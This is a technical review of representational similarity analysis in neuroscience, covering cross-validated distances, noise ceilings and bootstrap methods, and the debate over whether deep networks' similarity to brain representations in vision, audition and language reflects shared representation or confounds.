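A cross-validated distance can be negative. When the true distance is 0, noisy estimates can average 0 only if some of them are negative. Suppose the true difference between two patterns is zero in each of four channels, but noise produces differences of 1, −2, 1 and 0 in the first half of the data and 1, 1, −2 and 1 in the second. The products add up to 1 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −3. A geometrical distance can't be negative, so researchers in this field often use the word "dissimilarity" instead.

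Replacing negative estimates with zeros brings the bias back, so researchers should keep the negative values in the RDM when comparing it with a model. The exception is an analysis that only works on true distances, which can't be negative, such as some methods of drawing the geometry as a map.

Removing the bias makes the individual estimates less precise. The table below continues the example with 100 channels, using the same total amount of data for both methods and assuming normally distributed noise. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

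| True squared distance | Ordinary estimate | Cross-validated estimate, two halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 ± 28 | 0 ± 40 |
| 50 | 250 ± 35 | 50 ± 45 |

When the true distance is 0, cross-validating between two halves of the data doubles the variance of the estimated distance. Using ten runs raises it by only about 11%, so it is better to divide the data finely if each part contains every picture. In the simulation with four conditions, the two wrong models won equally often when distances were cross-validated. Researchers can also reduce noise before computing distances, for instance by replacing the recordings with the predictions of a model fitted to them.

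### Crossnobis distances

Channels differ in how noisy they are, and their noise is often correlated. Neighbouring voxels in particular tend to go up and down together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both by weighting the pattern differences with the inverse of the noise covariance matrix Σ, which holds each channel's noise variance and each pair's covariance. The cross-validated version has the name crossnobis. For *M* runs, with **δ**ₘ the difference between the two patterns in run *m*,

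d = [1 / *M*(*M* − 1)] Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ **δ**ₘᵀ Σ⁻¹ **δ**ₙ

where the first two sums run over all pairs of different runs. Some researchers also divide by the number of channels, so that they can compare regions of different sizes.

For example, the noise in two voxels might have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the responses to two pictures differ by 1 in each voxel, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2, whether the differences have the same sign or opposite signs. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 if the signs are the same and 10 if they are opposite. Noise usually moves the two voxels together, so it can easily produce such differences when the signs are the same but rarely when they are opposite. The Mahalanobis distance therefore measures how well a linear decoder could tell the pictures apart from a single measurement, if the noise is normally distributed.

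Two pictures that barely activate a region also get a crossnobis distance near 0 on average, whereas their correlation distance is near 1.

For a region of 500 voxels, Σ contains 125,250 different variances and covariances, more than most experiments can estimate reliably. Researchers therefore shrink the estimate towards a simpler one, usually by keeping the variances and multiplying all the covariances by a number below 1. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that a factor of about 0.6 tends to work well for fMRI.

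In tests on recordings from mouse visual cortex, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* found that dividing each cell's responses by the standard deviation of its noise clearly helped to distinguish brain areas. Also accounting for the noise covariances between cells helped only slightly more. Spike counts need different treatment because a neuron's responses usually vary more when it fires more. Taking the square root of the counts makes the variability more even.

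### Noise ceilings

Even a perfect model of a brain region would not correlate perfectly with the measured RDMs, because the measurements are noisy and people differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score such a model would get. Researchers don't have a perfect model, so they can't compute this score directly and instead calculate a range for it.

For the upper bound, researchers standardise each subject's distances (for Pearson's correlation) or convert them to ranks (for Spearman's). They then average the RDMs of all subjects and take the mean correlation between each subject's RDM and that average. Nili and colleagues prove that no other single RDM can have a higher mean correlation with these subjects' RDMs. The upper bound overestimates how well the true model would correlate with the data, because the average includes each subject's own noise. For the lower bound, researchers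 correlate each subject's RDM with the average of the other subjects' RDMs. This underestimates the true model's correlation, because an average of a few noisy RDMs is a poor estimate of the true RDM.

The gap between the bounds depends heavily on the number of subjects. Suppose any two subjects' RDMs correlate at 0.25 because they share one true geometry and have independent errors. The true RDM would then score 0.50, and the expected bounds would be roughly as follows.

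| Subjects | Lower bound | True RDM | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Studies report these bounds differently. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports both bounds for every time point in its EEG data and every region in its fMRI data. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports only the lower bound, and plots it beside the raw scores instead of dividing the scores by it. When a study does divide its scores by a bound, the choice of bound changes the result. In the example with five subjects, a network that scores 0.36 reaches 95% of the lower bound but only 57% of the upper bound.

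Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better data if the best one reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. A model that reaches the ceiling may still have faults that the recordings are too noisy to reveal, and two quite different networks can both reach a low ceiling.

### Generalising to new subjects and new images

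Researchers who report that network A matches the brain better than network B usually mean that this holds for people and images in general. They tested only some people and images, so they need to know how much the result would change with different ones.

The images are the harder part, because distances that share an image also share its measurement error. If all the true distances are 0 and every image has equal, independent noise, the estimates of two distances that share an image have a correlation of 0.25. The 6,903 distances among 118 images therefore provide far less evidence than 6,903 independent measurements would.

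Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how the errors in all the distances are related and used this to "whiten" RDMs, which transforms the distances so that their errors are uncorrelated and equal in size. Cosine similarity between whitened RDMs is more sensitive to differences between models. If the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean ones, it is mathematically the same as linear CKA, so a researcher who uses linear CKA already allows for the dependence between distances, but not for the noise bias.

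Researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how much a score would vary with new images. They draw images at random from the ones they tested, putting each back before drawing the next, until they have a set of the original size. They recompute the score for that set, repeat this many times, and measure how much the scores vary. Some images will appear more than once in a set. The researchers leave out the distance between an image and its own copy, since it is always zero and every model would predict it correctly.

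Many studies skip this and use only a *t*-test across subjects, which supports a conclusion about new people looking at the same images. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* shows how often that conclusion can be wrong when it is extended to other images. Its simulations compared two models that did equally well on 1,000 conditions, with a smaller set drawn for each experiment. Tests that ignored the choice of conditions should have declared a difference 5% of the time, but with 40 subjects they did so 60% of the time. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because one model nearly always has a small accidental advantage on the chosen images, and more subjects make that advantage easier to detect.

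The obvious remedy is to resample subjects and images together, but this counts the measurement noise three times. Resampling subjects already picks up the noise in their data, resampling images picks it up again, and doing both adds it once more. If σ²ₛ is the variance due to the choice of subjects, σ²ᵢ the variance due to the choice of images, and σ²ₙ the variance due to noise, the three bootstraps give approximately

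subjects only: σ²ₛ + σ²ₙ
images only: σ²ᵢ + σ²ₙ
both: σ²ₛ + σ²ᵢ + 3σ²ₙ

The correct total is σ²ₛ + σ²ᵢ + σ²ₙ. The corrected two-factor bootstrap obtains it by adding the first two results, doubling the sum and subtracting the third. With variances of 1 for subjects, 1 for images and 2 for noise, the three bootstraps give 3, 3 and 8, and the correction gives the correct total, 2 × (3 + 3) − 8 = 4. The uncorrected value of 8 would make the error bars about 41% too long, so real differences between networks would go unnoticed.

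The researchers tested the correction on simulated fMRI data. They fed photographs to AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and generated voxel responses from one of its layers by averaging nearby units and adding noise. They then checked whether the analysis identified that layer. The corrected bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with at least 20 subjects and 40 images, and a wrong layer scored significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. That rate would be higher for models that are more alike than AlexNet's layers.

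They also simulated small experiments by sampling from real data. In calcium recordings from mice, the corrected bootstrap was accurate with 40 or more images and slightly too cautious with fewer. They could test generalisation to new images but not to new subjects with the fMRI data, because it came from only five people.

In the simulations, analyses that ignored the averaging of neurons within each fMRI voxel systematically favoured the wrong network layer. Correct error bars don't fix this, because the mistake is in the model's predictions. The researchers got much better results when they allowed several amounts of averaging for each model and fitted the choice to the data. Because a model with adjustable settings can also fit noise, they fitted these settings on some subjects and images and scored the model on others.

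### Checks for reading an RSA result

The free rsatoolbox package includes these methods. Its developers recommend crossnobis distances with whitened cosine similarity when the data include independent repeats and the models predict the ratios between distances. For models that predict only the order of the distances, they recommend Spearman's correlation averaged over all ways of breaking ties. If the noise is uneven and there are no repeats, no choice of distance will reliably recover even the order, and they advise changing the experiment. A reader can check a published result against this advice:

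- Did the researchers cross-validate the distances? If not, every image should have had about the same number of usable presentations, in random order. Cosine similarity is a poor choice without cross-validation.
- Is there a noise ceiling, and which bound is it? With a handful of subjects the two bounds may be far apart, so "90% of the ceiling" could mean very different things.
- Do the error bars cover new images as well as new subjects? Below about 20 subjects or 40 images they may be unreliable. Two monkeys are too few for any statistical claim about monkeys in general.
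- What did the network have to beat? A correlation above zero is easy to get, because images that look physically alike tend to evoke similar patterns in almost any visual system. A comparison with rival models is much more informative.
- If the researchers fitted weights or other settings to brain data, did they score the network on images and subjects that played no part in the fitting?
- For fMRI, did they allow for the averaging within voxels before ranking the networks or layers?

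## The view that matching geometry shows shared representation

Kriegeskorte, DiCarlo, Yamins and Schrimpf have all used trained networks as models of the visual system. They argue that because such a network learns only to label objects in photographs, without any brain data, it is informative if it arranges pictures much as inferior temporal (IT) cortex does in a monkey or a person. A set of 100 pictures has 4,950 pairwise distances, which could take endlessly many values, so a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. More likely, recognising objects in natural images has only a few good solutions, and evolution and training each produced something close to the same one.

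If matching geometry shows shared representation, networks can help explain why the brain represents objects as it does. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, describe training on a task as a way to ask why the ventral stream computes what it does. If a network resembles IT more after learning to recognise objects than it does with random connections, the demands of recognition probably help explain IT's geometry. The view concerns only representations, so its supporters can accept that brains and networks produce them through very different mechanisms.

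The argument also implies that better networks should be more brain-like. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), Pepino, Riera and colleagues draw on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the more tasks a system can perform, the fewer representations will support all of them, so capable systems should converge on similar representations even if they learned from different kinds of data. These systems would include brains, which perform many of the same tasks as the networks.

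### The match between monkeys and people

Researchers first made this kind of comparison between two species. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used 92 colour photographs of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The monkey data came from 674 IT neurons in two animals, recorded one cell at a time. The human data came from fMRI of four people, with 316 IT voxels in each. The researchers built one RDM for each species from correlation distances.

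The two RDMs had a Pearson correlation of 0.49. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate objects. As the four-object example showed, a crude model that only separates animals from tools can score well on RSA, so matching within categories is a more demanding test. The RDMs also matched within categories, but unevenly, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones. The correlation was 0.66 among images of humans, but it was not significant among human faces alone (−0.05, from only 12 images).

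Clustering by category was much weaker in early visual cortex. The researchers ranked all the distances as percentiles. In human IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate image were on average 36 points further apart than pairs that were both animate or both inanimate. In early visual cortex, the difference was only about 5 points. Neither simple models based on colour, silhouettes or a simulation of V1 nor a more complex model of intermediate visual processing produced the clusters.

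These results support the view. The match held across species and between electrode and fMRI measurements, so it is hard to attribute to a quirk of either instrument. The simple models lacked it, so not every reasonable way of processing an image produces it. But a correlation of 0.49 means that the monkeys' distances account for only about a quarter of the variance in the human distances, and without a noise ceiling it is hard to tell how much of the rest is noise.

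Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded that IT has features suited to telling categories apart, and suggested that a model of IT would have to learn such features from labelled examples. They offered their images and RDMs to anyone who wanted to test such a model.

### The first successful networks

In *Deep supervised, but not unsupervised, models may explain IT cortical representation* (2014), Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reported that deep networks trained on labelled images might account for IT's geometry, but that models trained without labels did not.

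Yamins, Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), using a different method, linear predictivity, to compare networks with macaque neurons. Networks trained to categorise images explained a substantial share of the variance in higher visual areas, more than earlier models had. Networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to predict IT better. This is the main early evidence that networks that perform better are more brain-like, although Storrs and colleagues point out that it came from relatively shallow networks.

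### How much comes from training

A network's architecture alone might create some resemblance to the visual system, so a match with a trained network doesn't show that training produced the match. Even with random connections, an image-recognition network applies small filters to each part of the picture and combines the results over larger and larger areas. The visual system does something similar.

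Storrs and colleagues separated the two contributions using nine networks with 8 to 201 layers. All nine had been trained to sort about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into 1,000 categories. The researchers also made an untrained version of each network by replacing each layer's connection strengths with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings from IT in 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places.

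They also tested whether the networks had the right features in the wrong proportions. Suppose a network and V1 both respond to lines at every orientation, but the network devotes most of its units to vertical lines. It has the same features as V1, but its distances will exaggerate differences that involve vertical lines. Giving those units less weight would correct the distances without adding features.

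To reweight a layer, the researchers found the 100 directions along which its activity varied most across 3,020 other photographs. They computed an RDM for each direction and looked for the mixture of these RDMs that best matched the human one. They then combined the layers in the same way. They computed the scores on people and images not used in the fitting.

The table gives the average results as shares of the explainable variance, meaning the squared Spearman correlation with the human RDMs divided by the squared noise ceiling.

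| | Features in their original proportions | Features reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
| Trained networks | 19% | 48% |

According to the paper's abstract, trained networks accounted for "57% more of the explainable variance" than untrained ones. The 57% is a relative increase, from 12% to 19%, or 7 percentage points. Only five of the nine networks had any layer in which the trained version did significantly better, even on a lenient test. The researchers advise caution in treating the features a network learns as a guide to those in the ventral stream.

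The 124% improvement from reweighting is also relative. The paper describes it as a rise from 21% to 48%, but elsewhere gives 19% as the starting point for trained networks, which would make the gain about 150%. With either figure, reweighting helped trained networks far more than untrained ones, so training must have produced useful features that random connections lack, though not in the proportions found in IT. One likely reason for the mismatch is that ImageNet has no category for "person" or "face", while 20 of the 62 test images were human faces.

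There is disagreement about whether a match that needs reweighting should count. fMRI may pick up some of the brain's features more strongly than others, so even a perfect model might need reweighting to fit the recordings. But the argument from independent learning depends on the network never having seen brain data, and reweighting uses brain data, so that argument applies most directly to the 19%. Even this figure involved some fitting, because the researchers chose how much weight to give each layer by comparing the layers with human recordings.

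Reweighting also affected which layers matched which brain areas. Early layers should resemble V1 and late layers IT. In the trained networks before reweighting, however, the best-matching layer was on average 59% of the way through the network for V1 and 56% for IT, which was not a significant difference. After reweighting, the best matches were at 48% for V1 and 70% for IT, so in this dataset the expected order appeared only after fitting.

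Once trained and reweighted, all nine networks matched IT about equally well, and three were statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Storrs and colleagues infer that the networks' shared features, such as a deep hierarchy of local filters, matter more than their differences. They found no significant relation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its match to IT, but nine networks are too few to rule one out.

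### Brain-Score

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018 as a public benchmark for finding which networks are most brain-like. It applies the same tests to many networks, comparing them with recordings from the monkey ventral stream and with behaviour in object-recognition tasks.

The neural tests use linear predictivity, adjusted for noise in the recordings. The behavioural tests compare which images are easy or hard for the network and for people. Brain-Score ranks the networks by their average score across the tests.

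Because linear predictivity uses fitted weights, a high rank is not direct evidence that a network has the same geometry as the brain. The average also hides differences between tests, so a network that predicts IT well and behaviour badly can tie with one that does the reverse.

Early Brain-Score results partly supported the prediction that networks that perform better are more brain-like. Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy, but the trend levelled off among the most accurate networks.

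### Whether better vision networks are more brain-like

A plateau is not a serious problem for the view, since the best networks might already be near the limit of what the recordings can show. A decline would be harder to explain, and Linsley and colleagues report one for IT in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). Linsley, Feng and Serre make the point more generally in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

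A different method also shows a decline. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared only the part of a representation that helps tell two categories apart. They used recordings from 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories.

To compare how a monkey and a network represent boats and planes, for example, the researchers reduced each monkey's recordings to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the boats from the planes. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how boat-like or plane-like its representation is. They did the same for a network and correlated its decision variables with the monkey's. They calculated the correlation separately within each category, so separating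 boats from planes isn't enough for a high score. The same boats also have to be the most plane-like in both systems.

Noise lowers such correlations, so the researchers split each monkey's neurons, and each network's units, into two halves. The corrected score is

ρ = *r*_AB / √(*r*_AA × *r*_BB)

where *r*_AB is the typical correlation between halves of system A and halves of system B, and *r*_AA and *r*_BB are the correlations between the two halves of each system. If halves of different systems correlate at 0.3 and halves of the same system at 0.6, the corrected score is 0.5.

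| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks, with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Among the 43 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with the monkeys (correlation of −0.70). This is the opposite of what the view predicts. The networks trained on larger datasets had the lowest average agreement.

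The adversarially trained networks are a further problem for this view. Adversarial training adds images with adversarial perturbations to the training set so that the network learns to resist them. The nine networks trained this way were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, although one might expect the training to make a network's representation more human-like or monkey-like, because people are rarely fooled by these perturbations. The networks did become very similar to one another, despite their different architectures, and they agreed with each other more than the two monkeys did. They reached a shared solution that the monkeys did not share, even though agreement among networks is often taken as a sign that a task has one best solution.

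These results warrant caution because the sample was small, with two monkeys and 100 neurons per monkey. The researchers also took each network's activity from the layer just before the output, where Storrs and colleagues found that the match to human IT usually drops sharply. More accurate networks might have final layers that are more specialised for ImageNet's 1,000 labels but middle layers that are just as brain-like as those of less accurate networks. Qian and colleagues also note that two representations can have a high decision variable correlation and a low RSA score, or the reverse, so a decline on their measure doesn't necessarily mean that the overall geometry matches less well.

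### Evidence from sound and EEG

The prediction fits the evidence better for hearing. Pepino and colleagues compared 36 audio networks with two fMRI datasets, from 8 and 20 people. Participants in both had heard the same 165 two-second recordings of everyday sounds, including speech and music. They also tested the networks on six tasks, such as recognising spoken commands, musical genres and environmental sounds, and averaged the results.

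Networks that did better on the tasks also matched auditory cortex better. Across all 36 networks, the correlation between average performance and brain match was about 0.90 for linear predictivity and 0.81 to 0.84 for RSA, depending on the dataset. Much of this correlation came from a few weak networks. Without them, it fell to about 0.70 for linear predictivity and 0.44 to 0.50 for RSA.

The researchers also followed one network, EnCodecMAE, through its training. It was trained to fill in missing stretches of sound, without brain data or human labels for the sounds, but its RSA match to auditory cortex increased as training went on. This is good evidence that learning about natural sounds can make a representation more brain-like, because the earlier and later versions of the network have the same architecture.

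It is less clear that good performance makes the audio networks brain-like. A varied training set could separately improve both performance and brain match. EnCodecMAE matched the brain considerably less well when trained only on speech, and Pepino and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of test sounds may favour networks trained on a similar mixture. Among the competent networks, performance on the two speech tasks had little relation to brain match.

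Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, compared 32 networks with EEG from 10 people viewing photographs. Most of the networks were vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. Networks with better average scores on a set of visual benchmarks predicted the EEG more accurately, and the average score accounted for 61% of the variance in prediction accuracy. However, the *p* values reported for individual tasks match a sample of 14 networks, so this trend probably rests on fewer than half of the 32.

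Xiao and colleagues report RSA scores, but they first fitted weights to predict EEG from each network's activations, and then compared the geometry of the predicted EEG with that of the recorded EEG. The scores therefore don't show whether the networks' own geometry resembles the brain's. The networks also predicted EEG similarly well, with correlations between predicted and recorded EEG ranging only from 0.21 to 0.26.

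Networks have improved partly by getting larger and training on more data, so researchers have also looked for a link between scale and brain similarity, as Gokce and Schrimpf do for the visual system in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). Size made little difference in the EEG study. In one family of models, a version with 8 billion connection weights predicted EEG better than one with 32 billion. Xiao and colleagues also claim that design contributes 3.4 times as much as size. They get this figure by comparing the gap between a strong model with 38 billion weights and a weak model from another family with 7 billion to the largest gain they attribute to size. Because the two models differ in size as well as design, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of design.

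### Whether the view can accommodate the decline

Supporters can reply that ImageNet accuracy is the wrong measure of a good network. The brain uses vision to move around, handle objects and deal with other people, as well as to name things. A network that gets better at distinguishing 1,000 categories may be learning details that are useful for little else and that we have no reason to expect in a brain. The audio results fit this reply, since the tasks most closely related to brain match involved a wide variety of sounds.

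This makes the view more plausible but harder to test. If a network performs well and does not resemble the brain, the view's supporters can always say it learned the wrong task. To avoid this, they would have to specify in advance which tasks should make a network brain-like, and then train otherwise identical networks on those tasks and on others. Most studies of accuracy instead compare networks that differ in architecture, training data and task at once.

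Pepino and colleagues suggest looking for networks that perform well without resembling the brain, or that resemble it without performing well. The networks with high ImageNet accuracy and low agreement with the monkeys may be examples of the first kind, but accuracy on one task is weak evidence of the broad ability that the Platonic representation hypothesis is about.

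## The view that a high similarity score shows little

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers, Marin Dujmović and Gaurav Malhotra argue that a match too close to be a coincidence doesn't necessarily mean that a brain and a network represent objects in the same way. The researchers running a comparison may have chosen images that make two different systems look alike, or the score may depend on a detail of the analysis.

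### Features that vary together

Suppose one system represents only objects' shininess and another only their shape. If the test pictures show balloons, light bulbs and dogs, the two systems will have similar RDMs, because balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects and dogs differ from them in both. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. Shininess and shape are "second-order confounds" in these pictures, meaning that the distances between objects on one feature correlate with the distances on the other.

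Their first simulation replaces the brain and the network with two formulas. Each object is a point in a plane, and each formula gives the similarity of two points *x* and *y*:

first system: exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)
second system: (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The first depends only on the distance between the points, with σ setting how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The second depends only on the angle between them, as seen from the origin. The points (1, 4) and (4, 1) are 4.2 apart and lie in quite different directions, so both systems can give them a low similarity. The points (1, 1) and (4, 4) are also 4.2 apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system gives them the highest possible similarity.

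Dujmović and colleagues drew 100 points from two clusters, representing birds and bicycles, in which distance and angle were correlated. The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. With the same formulas but two other clusters, representing dogs and aeroplanes, in which distance and angle were not correlated, the correlation between the tables was low. The researchers call this dependence on the chosen inputs a modulation effect.

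They then tried it with real networks, using VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

1. They trained one copy of the network normally and measured how far apart the ten categories were in its representation.
2. They picked ten positions in the picture frame, one per category, so that the distances between the positions correlated with the distances between the categories.
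3. They changed a single pixel in every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained another copy on the altered photographs.

The second copy classified altered photographs perfectly and unaltered ones at close to chance, so it was relying on the pixel rather than the object. The first copy did equally well on both. On altered photographs, however, the RSA score between the two copies was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score between the copies was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the distances between categories.

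Another simulation used the monkey recordings of Majaj and colleagues. The researchers placed a small patch on each picture, at positions that correlated with the RDM of the monkeys' IT cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The last simulation used the pictures from the 2008 comparison of monkeys and people. The researchers chose the pixel positions by category, without using brain data. The positions for faces were near those for bodies, and both were far from those for inanimate objects. A network that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did.

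A weakness of the simulations with brain data is that the monkeys and people never saw the patches or pixels, although RSA requires both systems to receive the same inputs. When the networks received the pictures without patches, as the monkeys had, their match with IT was low. An ordinary RSA study would therefore have revealed that these particular networks were a poor match. A confound that occurs naturally in the pictures, such as texture, would be harder to detect because both systems would receive it.

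The last result is also less surprising than it looks, because even the "animal or tool" model in the earlier example scored well. The simple models in the 2008 study did not reproduce IT's clusters, which rules out some confounds but not all.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they inserted the confounds by hand and have not shown that such confounds explain any published match. However, they cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's finding that the match between networks and human visual cortex ranged from near the noise ceiling to nothing, depending on the pictures. A modulation effect would produce this pattern in real data, but the pattern could also mean that networks represent only some kinds of picture in a brain-like way.

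In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to remedy this by making pictures in which the suspected features vary separately. Replacing RSA with linear predictivity does not solve the problem. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the recordings of Majaj and colleagues to test which visual features allow networks to predict IT, and concluded that predictive accuracy is not a good measure of alignment.

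### Confounds in language data

Large language models predict brain activity during reading and listening better than earlier models did, and some researchers have inferred that these models process language as people do. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) challenge this inference in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. They reanalysed three datasets from an influential study, focusing on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages.

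The first problem was that earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so many test sentences had close neighbours in the training set. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a trivial predictor that used only this similarity. It did better than the language models and accounted for most of the variation in brain responses that they had explained.

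They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. Untrained language models still predicted the fMRI responses, which other researchers had taken as evidence that the architecture itself is brain-like. But these models explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. For trained models, these two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score. Hadidi and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*.

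Word meanings are part of language, so a model that uses them to predict brain activity has captured something relevant. Feghhi and colleagues also found that information about context and sentence structure explained a small additional amount of brain activity. Their detailed analysis covers short passages, where context can contribute less than in a long story. The analysis therefore gives little support to claims that these models combine words as the brain does, but it does not rule this out.

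### Results that depend on the measure

A score can also be high because of how researchers calculate it. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys, using several measures and five datasets. As the score rose, they checked whether a decoder could read experimental variables from the numbers, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

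In one dataset, linear CKA came close to its maximum of 1 even though the decoder did worse than on the real recordings. The same was true of linear regression with no penalty on large weights and no test on new data. The threshold for a good score also varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score (the Procrustes fit expressed as an angle and rescaled to run from 0 to 1) of just over 0.5 was enough in one, but another required more than 0.8.

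CKA can miss information because it gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose a brain region's activity varies in two directions, with ten times as much variance in the first as in the second. If a network reproduces the first direction exactly and lacks the second, then

CKA = 1 / √(1 + 0.1²) = 0.995

The angular Procrustes score is about 0.8. If the second direction carries what the animal needs for its task, CKA hardly registers the loss.

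Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers solely to raise the similarity score. A network trained on photographs, without any brain data, is much less likely to reach a high score this way. The finding is more worrying for researchers who use a similarity score as a training target, because training may raise the score without making the network compute what the brain computes.

CKA has a further problem when there are more units than images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA becomes unreliable in this situation, which is common with neural data. If *p* units and *q* neurons respond to *n* images with unrelated random noise, linear CKA is approximately

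√( *pq* / [(*p* + *n*)(*q* + *n*)] )

With 4,096 units, 100 neurons and 118 images, uncorrected CKA averages 0.67 for unrelated noise. Corrected versions average about zero.

Different measures can rank the same networks differently, as Cloos and colleagues found for networks trained on the tasks that monkeys had performed. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) made the same point about comparisons of networks with brains in a paper now called *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure*. The way scores are averaged also affects the overall result. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* found that behavioural tests accounted for 95% of the variance in networks' overall Brain-Score, while neural tests accounted for only 33%.

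A disputed result about V1 shows how much can depend on one step of an analysis. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a small network with random connections matched human V1 better than a trained network with the same architecture when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not when they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. Leutenegger, who had reported that result, reanalysed it in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) by applying 28 versions of RSA to the same fMRI recordings from three people. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 versions, the trained network was in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

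The untrained network's lead came from the average response of each voxel. Correlation distance removes each pattern's average across voxels, but not each voxel's average across images. If some voxels respond strongly to nearly every image, all the patterns share that profile. The profile dominates the patterns for images that drive V1 strongly and makes those patterns similar, so the RDM mostly reflects how strongly each image drives V1. Removing the profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, the lead was 0.116 with the profile included and disappeared when Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength.

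Linear predictivity favoured the trained network in both datasets, but by the same measure, maps of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. Leutenegger gives no error bars for the comparison between the maps and the networks.

Another of Leutenegger's studies tests whether rankings carry over from people to macaques. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared an untrained network with four copies, each trained with a different learning rule. The species' rankings did not correlate significantly in any area, but with only five networks, only identical or exactly reversed rankings could have been significant. The people and the monkeys also saw different pictures. Leutenegger later found that the software had processed two of the five networks differently. Correcting the error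 changed the order of the networks in V1, V4 and IT, and Leutenegger advises against using the published V4 and IT rankings. The study is poor evidence about species differences, but it shows that a small software error can reorder networks whose scores are close.

Supporters of similarity measures can reply that some measures are better than others and that researchers can test which. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures and found that Procrustes distance and linear CKA best separated trained from untrained networks and best tracked differences in behaviour. Linear predictivity did only moderately well. These results favour CKA more than Cloos and colleagues' results do, perhaps because networks that differ greatly in behaviour usually differ in their high-variance directions too.

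Some disagreements also have a simple explanation. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, and a step of this kind changed the V1 result. If researchers report the result with and without centring, a ranking is much less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Different networks with similar scores

A useful test of brain-likeness should distinguish between networks that work in different ways. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) report that similarity scores often fail to do this. They describe an earlier study by Conwell and colleagues (2024) in which very different architectures matched the brain about equally well. In that study, the variety of training images made the most consistent difference.

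Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings from 10 people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. The best matches included a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. For most brain areas, several networks were statistically hard to distinguish from the best one. When measured by linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all areas. Their RSA scores did not reach the level of similarity found between people.

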